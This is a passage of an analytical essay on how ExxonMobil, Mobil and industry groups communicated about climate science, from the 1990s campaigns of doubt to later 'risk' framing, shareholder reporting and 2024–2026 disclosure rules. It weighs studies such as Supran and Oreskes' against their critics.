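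Some months after the draft, the coalition attacked the IPCC's second assessment, in which scientists had found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. It accused Ben Santer, lead author of the chapter containing that finding, of improperly changing the text after governments had accepted it. Frederick Seitz of the Marshall Institute made the same charge in the *Wall Street Journal*. Santer replied that he had responded to comments from reviewers and governments, as the IPCC's rules required. Edwards and Schneider (1997), in *Broad Consensus or “Scientific Cleansing”?*, defended him and described the attack as a major, organised effort to discredit the report. Schneider was a prominent climate scientist and not a neutral judge. Exxon belonged to the coalition while its principal climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, was contributing to Santer's chapter.

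BP left the Global Climate Coalition in 1997, Shell in 1998 and Ford in 1999. When the coalition closed, it said it had served its purpose, because President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol.

### The API's definition of victory

In April 1998, four months after the Kyoto conference, about a dozen people drew up a "Global Climate Science Communications Plan" at the American Petroleum Institute (API) in Washington. They came from the API, Exxon, Chevron, the utility Southern Company and several policy groups, including the Marshall Institute. In their memo, which the Union of Concerned Scientists calls a "Roadmap", they proposed to recruit and train five scientists without a long record in the climate debate, send material to schoolteachers and open a climate data centre costing $5 million over two years.

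The drafters also defined "victory" as the point when ordinary citizens and the media recognised the uncertainties in climate science, this recognition had become the conventional wisdom, and people who promoted the Kyoto treaty on the basis of existing science appeared out of touch with reality.

These conditions all concern what people believe and don't depend on what researchers discover. Someone who honestly wants to wait for better evidence would want the uncertainty to shrink and could name a finding that would end the wait. The drafters may have sincerely thought the public had heard too much certainty, a defensible view in 1998. But even if scientists had resolved every major question the following year, that would not have counted as success by the drafters' own test.

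A participant, or someone close to one, leaked the memo, and the *New York Times* reported it within weeks. The organisers called the plan tentative and said nobody had formally approved it. The memo is therefore good evidence of what its drafters wanted but weak evidence of what the API later paid for.

### Exxon's papers and Mobil's advertisements

Because a single memo can mislead, Supran and Oreskes compared 187 documents from 1977 to 2014. These included the internal papers that journalists published and the research articles that ExxonMobil offered in its defence. For the company's public statements, they used 36 advertorials (paid advertisements written and laid out like opinion articles) that ran in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004.

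They coded each document according to whether its writers acknowledged that global warming is real and human-caused, doubted it, did both or took no position. Doubt can be honest, so they did not count it against the company if it was reasonable at the time. They excused doubts about whether the planet was warming up to 1990 and doubts about the human cause up to 1995, the dates at which they judged that the IPCC had first reached each conclusion. Their results were:

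| | Documents | Took a position | Acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches and pamphlets | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

The company expressed only doubt in 21 (81%) of the 26 advertorials that took a position. Its scientists expressed more doubt than was reasonable in one of 47 papers. Weeks before the 1997 Kyoto climate conference, Mobil wrote in an advertorial that "the science of climate change is too uncertain to mandate a plan of action". In another advertorial that year, it called for research partnerships to reach a consensus view, although the IPCC had published one two years earlier.

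The audiences also differed. The median peer-reviewed paper had 21 citations from other researchers, while the *Times* had millions of readers. Mobil paid a discounted rate of about $31,000 per advertorial in 2016 dollars, so all 36 would have cost roughly $1.1 million.

The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance for reasonable doubt. Without that allowance, 11 of the 18 internal documents contained both acknowledgement and doubt, four contained only doubt and three only acknowledgement. Exxon's staff were franker about the science in these documents than the company was in its advertorials, but they were not certain. The comparison with the peer-reviewed papers is stronger because many of the papers appeared in the same years as the advertorials. However, Kheshgi, ExxonMobil's main climate scientist, co-wrote 52 of the 72 papers, so they are a better record of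 Kheshgi's views than of opinion across the company.

### ExxonMobil's objections

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review Supran and Oreskes's study. The company filed her report in a Texas court in March 2018, as part of its attempt to question officials who had sued oil companies. Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change* sets out her objections. She argued that people who code documents should not know what the researchers hope to find. Supran and Oreskes did the coding themselves, and Oreskes had tweeted in 2015 that "of course" Exxon had misled the public. Neuendorf also objected to the choice of documents, the use of outside context in coding and the treatment of Exxon and Mobil as one company. She added that nobody can tell from the content of a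 text what effect it had on the public.

She was right that the coders were not blind. Supran and Oreskes both coded a random fifth of the documents and agreed on the overall position in 89% of cases. That is a good rate, but it shows only that two people with similar opinions applied the rules consistently, not that a neutral coder would have agreed. ExxonMobil could have settled this by paying outside coders to recode the same documents, but it has published no such test. The gap between 12% and 83% is also too wide for a moderate coding bias to have produced all of it.

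Her point about effects is also fair. The study measures what the company published, not what readers came to believe, so it is only limited evidence that the company "misled" them.

The ExxonMobil vice-president Vijay Swarup raised the other two objections in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), published in the same journal as the study. He complained that the researchers had used less than 3% of the available advertorials and that the environmental group Greenpeace had collected the sample. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that most of the company's advertorials had nothing to do with climate. They also searched newspaper archives and checked 1,448 advertisements. This raised the number of advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position from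 26 to 39, and lowered the share expressing only doubt from 81% to 72%. Greenpeace's selection had slightly exaggerated the pattern but not created it. Of all 61 advertorials they found that took a position, dating from 1972 to 2009, 51% expressed only doubt.

Swarup's objection about the two companies is more serious. Before Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999, the regular advertorials in the *Times* were Mobil's, while nearly all the internal documents came from Exxon. Supran and Oreskes labelled each advertorial correctly by company, but their headline comparison was still largely between Exxon's internal documents and Mobil's advertorials. For example, the plan to "emphasize the uncertainty" was Exxon's, but Mobil ran the climate advertorial that followed it in 1989.

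Their reply included evidence about Mobil itself. In a 1983 status report, Mobil's staff wrote that carbon dioxide would probably double within the next century, and that some theories implied 1.7 to 3.3°C of warming. They noted considerable uncertainty but warned that governments might restrict fossil fuels if the issue became an urgent national concern. The report and Bernstein's primer show that people inside Mobil understood the mainstream science well before the company attacked it in print. The distinction between Exxon and Mobil no longer matters after 1999, because ExxonMobil inherited both companies' files and kept publishing doubt.

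Supran and Oreskes spent much of their reply pointing out that ExxonMobil had paid Neuendorf and that no journal had reviewed her report. Swarup should have disclosed the payment. But raising it does not answer Neuendorf's point about blind coding, any more than ExxonMobil answers the study by pointing out that it received funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, Oreskes and Supran (2017) had themselves complained when the company said they were motivated by money.

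### What Exxon told its employees

Newer evidence comes from Exxon's staff magazines. In *INDRA*, Akselrad and Proctor (2026) introduce a search tool for industry archives that runs on Anthropic's language model Claude. They searched Exxon documents for the word "climate" and found 1,547 uses in 241 of them. No staff magazine from 1931 to 1991 used the word to mean the planet's climate system or mentioned that industry might be warming it.

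Climate change appeared in *Exxon Today*, a newsletter for employees, in 1992, the year of the Rio summit. That September the newsletter ran an article called "Facts Belie Greenhouse Scare" beside a cartoon of a judge convicting a jar of carbon dioxide because it looks guilty. A neighbouring article cited the Marshall Institute. In November 1997, just before Kyoto, employees read that the link between fossil fuels and warming was "only a belief, shrouded in uncertainty, not scientific knowledge". A January 1999 article denied that global warming was a proven threat.

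These articles matter to the argument over the two companies because all of them came from Exxon before the merger. Separately from anything Mobil printed in the *Times*, Exxon was telling its own workers that global warming was unproven, a decade after its planning department had circulated a forecast of it. The magazines also suggest that studies of advertising overlook employees as an audience. Employees vote, talk to neighbours and sometimes testify at hearings, and they will probably defend their industry with more conviction if they believe it is falsely accused.

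Akselrad and Proctor describe this as a coordinated denial campaign. The headlines follow a consistent line, but the magazines don't show who set it. The researchers report that "anthropogenic" never appears in the archive's fossil fuel magazines, but this is weak evidence because a refinery newsletter would rarely use that word on any subject. Their word counts involve no AI. A separate program checks quotations against the scanned text, so the quotations are more dependable than Claude's summary of how Exxon's language changed.

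### Who paid, and what the sums measure

People often misuse the best-known figure for the cost of organised doubt, $900 million a year. It comes from *Institutionalizing delay* (2014) by the sociologist Robert Brulle, who used tax records to study 91 American think tanks, advocacy groups and trade associations that opposed climate action. Their combined income averaged just over $900 million a year between 2003 and 2010. Some news reports presented this as the amount spent on fighting climate policy, but it is the organisations' total income, and many of them, such as the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, also work on taxes, health care and defence. If a think tank with an income of $80 million gives a twentieth of its effort to climate, it spends $4 million on it but adds the full $80 million to the total. The organisations' climate spending was certainly much smaller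 than their combined income.

Brulle also traced about $64 million a year, roughly 7% of the total income, to foundations, most of them conservative. Much of that money was also for general purposes. Tax records leave out most gifts from individuals and companies, so the figure underestimates outside support. The share of foundation money that passed through Donors Trust and Donors Capital Fund, which let donors remain anonymous, grew from about 3% to more than 20% over the period. Traceable grants from ExxonMobil and the Koch foundations fell at the same time, but Brulle could not tell whether the same donors had switched to giving anonymously.

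Direct corporate grants were much smaller. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted nearly $16 million in grants from ExxonMobil to 43 organisations between 1998 and 2005, or about $2 million a year, a small sum for a company that earns billions. ExxonMobil replied that it supported many policy groups and did not control what they said. In 2008 it announced that it would stop funding several groups whose position on climate could distract from the discussion of how to supply energy responsibly. The Global Climate Coalition's budget was also small, at about $1.7 million in 1997.

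Brulle's figures cannot show whether corporate money changed what organisations wrote. Justin Farrell, a sociologist at Yale, addressed this in *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016). He collected 40,785 texts, about 39 million words, that 164 organisations produced from 1993 to 2013, and used software to sort them into topics by which words tended to occur together. He then compared organisations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations with those that had not. The funded groups were more likely to produce texts that polarised the issue. They also wrote more about themes such as natural climate cycles and the benefits of carbon dioxide, and increasingly so over time.

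The difference between the groups is equally consistent with companies paying for particular arguments and with companies finding organisations that already made those arguments and helping them make more. Farrell's data cannot fully separate the two explanations. The result would be much the same for newspaper readers, since the funders' preferred themes became more common either way.

The largest sums went to advertising. Brulle, Melissa Aronczyk and Jason Carmichael found in *Corporate promotion and climate change* (2020) that five major oil companies spent about $3.6 billion promoting their reputations between 1986 and 2015, or about $120 million a year. Spending rose when the media and Congress paid more attention to climate change. The total excludes lobbying. It includes all corporate image advertising, much of it about jobs or cleaner energy, so it is not an estimate of what the companies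 spent on spreading doubt about the science.

### Money for universities

Oil companies gave universities far more money than they gave contrarian groups, and the university research they funded was mostly sound. Stanford's Global Climate and Energy Project, for example, began in 2002 and studied low-emission technologies, and its researchers did not dispute global warming. Sponsors pledged $225 million over about a decade, including up to $100 million from ExxonMobil.

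ExxonMobil's connection with Stanford also let it appear beside mainstream scientists while its leader rejected their main conclusion. Exxon's staff had noted in 1978 that climate research would have "great public relations value". In 2002 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in a speech that science had not demonstrated a link between fossil fuels and warming. A year later the company published an advertorial signed by the Stanford project's director, Lynn Orr, and carrying the university's seal. Orr wrote that people were changing the planet's chemistry on a global scale, and Supran and Oreskes counted the text as an acknowledgement of climate change.

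It is harder to establish whether sponsors also influence research. In *Big Oil Goes to College* (2010), Jennifer Washburn examined ten agreements between energy companies and American universities, and found that in nine of them academics lacked a majority on the main governing body. Such an agreement gives a sponsor the means to influence which questions researchers study, but does not prove that any sponsor did so.

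For *Favourability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centres* (2022), Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp used software to score the tone of more than a million sentences in about 1,700 reports from 26 centres. Centres that depended on fossil fuel money wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Less dependent centres wrote more neutrally about gas and more favourably about solar and hydropower. Tone is a crude measure, since a favourable sentence about gas may well be correct. Companies may also choose to fund centres that already favour gas. The study gives readers a reason to check who funded a report on gas, but doesn't show that the funded reports are wrong.

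### Why uncertainty is a poor reason to wait

The industry used this doubt to argue against climate policy. In 1998 an Exxon publication compared the Kyoto Protocol to insurance and concluded that, because nobody clearly understood the risks, "it doesn't seem to be a good time to buy the policy". This reverses the usual logic of insurance, since people insure their houses because they do not know whether there will be a fire.

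A small calculation shows when uncertainty strengthens the case for acting. Suppose that damage rises with the square of warming, so that doubling the warming quadruples the damage. This is close to what some widely used economic models assume. If the planet will certainly warm by 3°C, then:

Damage = 3² = 9

Now suppose scientists are less sure and see an even chance of 1.5°C or 4.5°C. The average is still 3°C, but:

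Expected damage = (1.5² + 4.5²) ÷ 2 = (2.25 + 20.25) ÷ 2 = 11.25

Uncertainty has raised the expected damage by a quarter, because the bad outcome adds more damage than the good outcome removes. When damage equals the square of the warming, the increase equals the variance of the warming, which is 2.25 here. A company that persuades people that the science is very uncertain should therefore make them more willing to pay for emissions cuts, unless it also persuades them that the average forecast is too high.

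The result depends on how damage increases with warming. If damage rose in a straight line, uncertainty would not affect expected damage, and if damage levelled off at high temperatures, uncertainty would lower expected damage. Few economists expect damage to level off within this range.

There is still a respectable case for waiting, because people may learn more about the danger. Suppose a cut in emissions costs 4 and lowers warming by one degree. In the same units, it prevents damage of 2 if warming would have been mild and 8 if it would have been severe. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is 5, so cutting today gives an expected gain of 1. But if scientists will soon discover which case is true, and the cut will work equally well then, a government can wait and pay only in the severe case. Its expected gain is then half of 8 − 4, or 2, which is twice the gain from cutting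 today. Keeping the choice open is valuable because a government that closes a power station today cannot recover the money if the danger turns out to be small.

Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds argued in *Nature* in 1996 that the world could reach the same eventual concentration of carbon dioxide more cheaply by cutting emissions slowly at first, because companies could replace equipment when it wore out and use better technology later. Richels worked for the American electricity industry's research institute, but the argument is sound economics, and the three explicitly warned against reading it as a case for doing nothing.

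Waiting is the better choice only if people learn quickly and lose little in the meantime. If delay halves the effect of the cut, from one degree to half a degree, the expected gain from waiting falls from 2 to about 0.1, which is much worse than acting at once. In this example, the late cut must achieve almost three-quarters of a degree to match the early one. New coal plants built during the wait are also irreversible investments, and their carbon dioxide emissions are in practice irreversible too. Mobil's staff noted in 1983 that some scientists wanted plans made soon because any corrective action would take so long.

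Scientific uncertainty about warming shrank slowly. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and did not narrow it substantially until 2021, when it estimated 2.5 to 4°C. During those 42 years people emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in all of history before 1979.

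## From doubt to "risk": how ExxonMobil adopted the language of climate risk

ExxonMobil began regularly calling climate change a "risk" in its newspaper advertisements in 2000, just after the merger. For several years the advertisements also openly doubted the science, but by 2009 the language of risk had replaced that doubt. People normally treat a risk as a reason to act, as when engineers build bridges to survive floods that may never come. But a company can also use the word to present something that is already happening as a mere possibility, so that monitoring it seems enough.

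In ExxonMobil's 2005 Corporate Citizenship Report, a member of the public asked why the company would not recognise that climate change was real. ExxonMobil answered that it "recognizes the risk of climate change and its potential impact". A hurried reader would take this for a yes, but the answer described climate change as a possibility rather than something already happening.

Risk framing presents a danger as a matter of likelihood and severity to be managed, rather than as an established fact or an emergency. The phrase "the risk of climate change" is ambiguous because "risk" combines chance and harm, and the chance could apply to the warming, to its cause or only to its consequences. In 2005, the damage that warming would do by 2100 could accurately be called a risk, because nobody knew how large it would be. The warming itself was not a risk, because thermometers had already recorded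 it, and the IPCC had detected a human influence ten years earlier.

### How often the company used the word

Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil’s climate change communications*, used software to compare the vocabulary of 180 documents. These were the 32 internal papers and 72 peer-reviewed publications from their earlier work, and 76 advertorials from the *New York Times*, dated 1972 to 2009. The advertorials were all the ones they had found that took a position on whether global warming is real and human-caused, serious or solvable. The main counts were:

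| | ExxonMobil advertorials (after the merger) | Mobil advertorials | Internal documents | Peer-reviewed papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Risk" or "risks" | 46 | 3 | 7 | 261 |
| "Climate risk" and similar phrases | 26 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| "Demand" | 32 | 8 | 21 | 422 |
| Total words | 18,020 | 16,121 | 69,802 | 716,477 |

Only one of Mobil's three uses of "risk" referred to the risk of global warming or greenhouse gases. After the merger, the word appeared about once per advertorial, ten times as often as in an average *Times* article.

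Raw counts can mislead when one set of texts is longer than another, so Supran and Oreskes calculated a frequency score, which compares rates:

Score = rate in ExxonMobil advertorials ÷ (rate in ExxonMobil advertorials + rate in Mobil advertorials)

A word that only Mobil used scores 0, a word that only the merged company used scores 1, and a word that both used equally often scores 0.5. ExxonMobil used "risk" or "risks" 46 times in 18,020 words, or 25.5 times per 10,000. Mobil's rate was 3 in 16,121, or 1.9 per 10,000. The score is therefore:

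25.5 ÷ (25.5 + 1.9) = 0.93

The published score is 0.94. The difference seems to come from the word totals, because swapping them between the two companies gives exactly 0.94. The same swap raises the score for "energy" from 0.72 to the published 0.76. Supran and Oreskes probably either mislabelled the totals in their methods section or switched them in the calculation, but neither mistake would affect their conclusion.

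The frequency score exaggerates the importance of rare words, since a word that appears once in one set and never in the other still scores 0 or 1. Supran and Oreskes therefore also used a log-likelihood test, which compares the actual counts with those expected if both companies had used the word at the same rate. With the totals as printed, the expected split of the 49 uses is about 26 and 23, but the actual split was 46 and 3. The test statistic is about 41, or 50 with the totals swapped, and it would exceed 10.8 by chance less than once in a thousand times. The true odds are less extreme because the test treats each use as independent, and a copywriter who puts "risk" in a headline will probably repeat it below. A difference this large would still be statistically significant under a stricter test.

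The ratio of "climate change" to "global warming" also rose, from 3-to-1 before the merger to 34-to-1 after it. This is weaker evidence of a strategy, because "climate change" was already the standard term in science and diplomacy. The merged company also used "global warming" only twice, so two more uses would have halved the ratio.

Supran and Oreskes also looked at which words tended to appear near "climate change" and "global warming". In Mobil's advertorials the most closely associated word was "science", followed by "gases" and "debate", and in ExxonMobil's it was "risk". They found the same association with "risk" in ExxonMobil's main public reports on climate from 2002 to 2019, which DeSmog's *New Study Decodes ExxonMobil’s ‘Modern’ Climate Misinformation* (2021) treats as the study's central result.

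They then ran a topic model, the same kind of word-grouping software that Justin Farrell had used, and named the resulting groups themselves. The model put "risk" with "demand", "needs", "economy" and "technology", in a group they called the energy and emissions challenge. This group most distinguished the advertorials from the other documents. The internal and scientific documents stood out for groups about carbon dioxide, temperature and climate models. ExxonMobil therefore used "risk" mostly when discussing how to supply the world with energy.

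### The "Fossil Fuel Savior" frame

Software can find unusual words but cannot determine what argument they serve, so Supran and Oreskes read the advertorials and classified the arguments themselves. They looked for frames. A frame is a way of describing an issue that emphasises some facts over others, so that a particular problem, cause, moral judgement and solution seem natural. They found three:

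- Scientific Uncertainty: nobody has proved human-caused warming, so scientists should do more research.
- Socioeconomic Threat: binding policies such as the Kyoto Protocol would damage prosperity, so companies should act voluntarily.
- Fossil Fuel Savior: warming is a risk that comes with meeting people's need for energy, and new technology will deal with it in the long run.

In the Fossil Fuel Savior frame, the problem is a "risk" caused by consumer demand. The moral judgement favors energy use because it weighs specific benefits against an unspecified harm. In a 2009 advertorial, ExxonMobil described a "dual challenge" of providing energy and protecting the environment. It listed benefits of energy, such as lighting homes and raising living standards, but mentioned "the risks of climate change" without naming any.

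The solution ExxonMobil offered, new technology, also favoured the company. It presented itself as a leading investor in research and told readers in 2002 that the technology would almost certainly take decades. In three advertorials in 2005, it predicted that wind and solar power would meet about 1% of world energy demand by 2030, a share they passed by the early 2020s. But its broader forecast that the world would still depend on fossil fuels has been accurate, since they still supply roughly four-fifths of the world's energy. That forecast could still serve as an excuse, especially because ExxonMobil could help to make it come true.

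This part of the study is more subjective than the word counts. The researchers chose the categories, drawing on earlier studies of fossil fuel companies' messages. "Savior" is their word, not ExxonMobil's, but all the quotations come from published advertisements, so readers can judge whether the label fits.

### "Demand" and the customer's responsibility

After "risk", the most useful word in this frame was "demand". In 1999 Mobil wrote that "growing demand will boost CO2 emissions". In 2008 ExxonMobil predicted that energy demand would rise by about 30% by 2030 and that the world would call on oil and gas to meet it. Both statements describe the company as responding to what its customers do. The advertorials contain the word "consumers" 21 times, while the internal documents, which are twice as long, never use it. Relative to length, Exxon's staff wrote "fossil fuel" almost eight times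 as often as the advertorials did. In a 1982 memo, they plainly acknowledged that Exxon's main business was connected to the buildup of carbon dioxide.

If customers cause the problem, they should also solve it. In 2007 ExxonMobil suggested that readers use electricity sensibly, heat and cool their homes efficiently, improve their petrol mileage and check their household emissions with an online calculator. The advice was reasonable, but none of it required ExxonMobil to produce less oil.

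BP did this even more successfully. Between 2004 and 2006, its American "beyond petroleum" advertising campaign, which cost more than $100 million a year, popularised the idea of a personal "carbon footprint". In 2019 it launched another campaign, "Know your Carbon Footprint". Supran told Inside Climate News (*From Denial to Ambiguity*) that ExxonMobil's language was not unique, and gave BP as an example. But he and Oreskes have no comparable set of BP's internal papers, so they can show what BP told the public but not how its staff discussed responsibility in private.

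The argument about customers has a true premise. Most of the carbon dioxide from a barrel of oil comes from customers burning the fuel, and people do want to drive and heat their homes. If ExxonMobil alone cut production, its rivals would probably replace much of the missing oil. But buyers and sellers can both be responsible for a sale, and customers can choose a cleaner product only if someone offers it at a price they can afford. The likely response from rivals is also a good reason for governments to limit every producer at once.

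Lawyers have already used the argument in court. Several Californian cities sued five oil companies for the costs of climate change. In 2018 Chevron's lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, told the judge that emissions came from the way people live and use energy, not from producing oil. The judge dismissed the case and asked whether it would be fair to ignore "our own responsibility in the use of fossil fuels". His question resembles the argument in the advertorials, though nothing suggests that he took it from them.

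Talk of individual responsibility may also weaken support for government action. Supran and Oreskes cite an experiment by Risa Palm and colleagues in which people who read messages about changing their own behaviour became less willing to change it or to support candidates who favoured climate action. One experiment with short messages cannot measure the effect of a decade of advertising, but the result suggests that personal advice is a poor substitute for policy.

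### Whether "risk" is just the normal word

Scientists, insurers and central banks all write about climate risk, and many of them want much faster cuts in emissions. Supran and Oreskes concede this, and accept that "risk" is ordinary academic and everyday language that correctly describes future damage or the danger of stranded assets. They object to ExxonMobil applying it to things that have already happened, such as sea level rise.

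The counts allow a partial check, because ExxonMobil's own scientists also wrote about risk. Their papers used the word 3.6 times per 10,000 words, about a seventh of the rate in the merged company's advertorials. But physicists who model heat flows have little reason to discuss risk, so the gap partly reflects the difference between a journal article and an advertisement. A fairer test, which Supran and Oreskes did not run, would compare the advertorials with other texts that advise the public, such as the IPCC's summaries for governments or insurers' reports.

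Another weakness is that the internal papers end in 2002, before ExxonMobil did most of its writing about climate risk, so they show almost nothing about what its staff said privately in those later years. Historians have the plan for the campaign of doubt, in which Exxon decided to "emphasize the uncertainty", but Supran and Oreskes cite no similar memo about "risk". They also mention other researchers who found that the word spread through several big oil companies' reports in the 2000s. The whole industry may have followed the same strategy, or its writers may have picked up the corporate language of the time.

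The best evidence of a motive comes from the journalist Steve Coll, who wrote a history of ExxonMobil. Coll writes that in the mid-2000s the company tried to move closer to the scientific consensus without admitting that any of its earlier positions were wrong, because doing so might encourage lawsuits. "Risk" suited this purpose because the company used nearly the same phrase in 1989 and 2000, when it was also disputing the science, and in 2009, when it was not, so it never had to announce that it had changed its mind.

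Cigarette makers had faced the same problem a few years earlier. In a 1996 training manual, R.J. Reynolds instructed new employees to call smoking "a risk factor" but "not a proven cause". According to the historian Robert Proctor, such wording helps a company in court because it is strong enough for the company to claim that it warned its customers, but too weak to count as a confession that its product kills them. ExxonMobil wrote in 2001 that "most people acknowledge that human-induced climate change is a long-term risk". The company can point to that sentence if a court asks whether the public knew about the danger, but no document shows that it chose the wording for this reason.

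ExxonMobil spokesman Casey Norton called the study part of a litigation strategy and accused Oreskes of failing to disclose her work for the law firm Sher Edling. She had billed the firm for three and a half hours in 2017, and the paper's declaration of interests does not mention this work. She should have declared it, but anyone with the advertorials can repeat the word counts, which Norton did not dispute in his reported remarks.

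The change in language is therefore well established. The evidence that ExxonMobil deliberately used it to evade responsibility is reasonably good but circumstantial.

### The 2014 report to shareholders

Investors need more specific information about climate risk than an advertisement gives, because they could lose money if they misjudge what a company's oil is worth. They often ask for scenario analysis, in which a company estimates how its business would perform in several possible futures, including one in which governments limit warming to 2°C.

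In early 2014, shareholder groups were petitioning ExxonMobil to analyse whether its reserves could become stranded. Akin Gump's *Climate Change Disclosure* recounts that the company agreed to report on the question. ExxonMobil published the main report, *Energy and Carbon*, in March 2014 with the subtitle *Managing the Risks*. The company wrote that it was "confident that none of our hydrocarbon reserves are now or will become 'stranded'".

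Crooks (2014), in *Exxon Warns Global Warming Targets 'Unlikely' to be Met*, reported that ExxonMobil accepted that emissions from fossil fuels were raising temperatures, but argued that governments would not restrict fuel enough to affect its reserves. The company judged a "low carbon scenario" that would limit warming to 2°C "highly unlikely" because the policies would cost more than societies would bear. It estimated that an average American household would pay almost $2,350 a year in carbon costs by 2030, about 5% of the median income before tax.

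Part of this reasoning was sound. ExxonMobil expected to produce its proved reserves, the oil and gas it was reasonably certain it could extract profitably, within sixteen years on average. Even under fairly strict policies, there would still be a market for oil in the 2020s. But the company also planned to invest nearly $40 billion in 2014, much of it in projects that would produce for decades. Its argument about existing reserves did not settle whether it should look for more.

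ExxonMobil also made the scenario easier to dismiss. It described an 80% cut in worldwide emissions by 2040 in one passage and by 2050 in another. An IPCC review published the following month found that most pathways with a good chance of staying below 2°C required cuts of 40 to 70% by 2050. A reader could agree that an 80% cut by 2040 was highly unlikely and still think that much milder limits would hurt ExxonMobil.

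The think tank Carbon Tracker raised a more practical objection. Argus Media's *ExxonMobil underestimates CO2 risks* reports Carbon Tracker's finding that heavy oil and tar sands grew from 7.5% of ExxonMobil's proved reserves in 2007 to 17% in 2013. The company's own appendix gives the same share for 2013. These fuels are expensive to extract, so they are the first to become unprofitable when the oil price falls. Climate policy could lower that price long before any ban on oil.

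### What an honest statement of risk would include

An honest statement should first give a probability. Suppose an oil sands project would earn $10 billion under weak climate policy and lose $8 billion under strict policy. "Highly unlikely" might mean a 2% chance of strict policy or a 20% chance. The expected profits are:

At 2%: (0.98 × 10) − (0.02 × 8) = $9.6 billion

At 20%: (0.80 × 10) − (0.20 × 8) = $6.4 billion

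The project's expected value falls by a third across the range of probabilities that "highly unlikely" could mean. The IPCC avoids this problem by defining its terms, so that "very unlikely" means a chance of 10% or less. ExxonMobil gave no figure for "highly unlikely". Citing competition, it did not publish the assumptions behind its investments. It also declined an optional disclosure of how its reserves would change at different oil prices, partly because rivals might learn about its projects. That concern hardly applies to an estimate of what governments will do, though it is a fair reason to keep the costs of a particular field secret.

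The statement should also specify what might happen and when. John Laurmann did this for the oil industry in 1980, giving a temperature, a year and a consequence for each step of his forecast. *Energy and Carbon* gave precise figures for energy demand in 2040 and for the cost of climate policy to American families, but none for the damage from warming. ExxonMobil said it did not model temperature because the necessary data were well beyond its ability to measure or verify, though its planners had circulated a fairly accurate temperature forecast in 1982. A company can reasonably leave temperature modeling to specialists, and ExxonMobil did compare its expected emissions with an IPCC scenario. But it did not tell shareholders that the IPCC associated that scenario with roughly 2.4°C of warming by the end of the century, above the limit they had asked about.

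Finally, an honest statement commits the company to do something if the risk grows. ExxonMobil deserves some credit for requiring its business units to include a proxy cost of carbon in their funding requests. This assumed price, which represented future climate policies, reached about $80 a ton in some rich countries by 2040 and could stop a project from going ahead. But ExxonMobil wrote that the low carbon scenario would need a price of over $200 a ton by 2050, so projects approved at the lower price could still fail if governments met their target. The company also did not name any event, such as a carbon price above a certain level in its main markets, that would lead it to stop approving oil sands projects.

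In 2014, ExxonMobil was precise about the costs of acting on climate change but vague about the costs of waiting. Companies write vaguely about many things, and vagueness is not necessarily dishonest, but it is suspicious when it is this selective. ExxonMobil could also influence the outcome it was forecasting. Unlike an insurer, which cannot affect whether a hurricane comes, an oil company that predicts weak climate policy can lobby for it.

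### Disclosure rules in 2025 and 2026

Investors got more disclosure from ExxonMobil by voting. In May 2017, a majority of votes at its annual meeting supported a proposal for a report on the effects of 2°C policies. ExxonMobil's *2018 Energy and Carbon Summary* (2018) has chapters on 2°C scenarios and their possible effect on its reserves, although the company had said in 2014 that it did not develop alternative outlooks.

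In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tried to make companies' disclosure of such information standard. Its three Democratic members outvoted two Republicans to adopt a climate disclosure rule. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, the requirements covered material climate risks, internal carbon prices, scenario analysis and, for larger companies, material greenhouse gas emissions. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

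The rule has never taken effect. Business groups and Republican states sued, and the SEC suspended it in April 2024. The commission stopped defending it in March 2025, after Republicans had taken control. That September a federal appeals court paused the case until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or defended it again (Bloomberg Government, *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them*). On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the whole rule, saying that it exceeded the commission's legal authority and cost companies more than the information was worth to investors (AP, *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas*, 2026). Environmental groups replied that investors would lose data they needed to judge financial risks. The comment period ended in August, and the law firm A&O Shearman expects final versions of the commission's main disclosure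 proposals in early 2027 (*The SEC’s Public Company Agenda*, 2026).

Companies must still disclose material climate risks under older rules, as Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) points out. But each company makes the first judgement about what is material. A company that privately considers strict climate policy highly unlikely can decide that the risk is not material, and investors will not see the estimate behind that decision.

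California passed broader laws, but a federal appeals court blocked much of them in a preliminary ruling on 9 November 2026 (Simpson Thacher, 2026). Companies must still report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. For now they need not publish reports on climate-related financial risk or count emissions from the rest of their supply chain, including customers' use of their products. For an oil company, customers' emissions are by far the largest part of the total. The court thought that requiring this information probably violated companies' freedom of speech.

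Shareholders may soon find it harder to ask for climate risk disclosure themselves. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which requires companies to include qualifying shareholder proposals in the material they send before annual meetings. Mondaq's *Speaking Sustainability* (2026) explains that disputes over such proposals would then move to state law, negotiations with companies and possibly the courts. Attanayake (2026) notes in *SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* that shareholder proposals are not legally binding, but companies can feel pressure to take them seriously. ExxonMobil wrote its 2014 report because shareholders had used this procedure.

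## Arguments for delay that accept climate change

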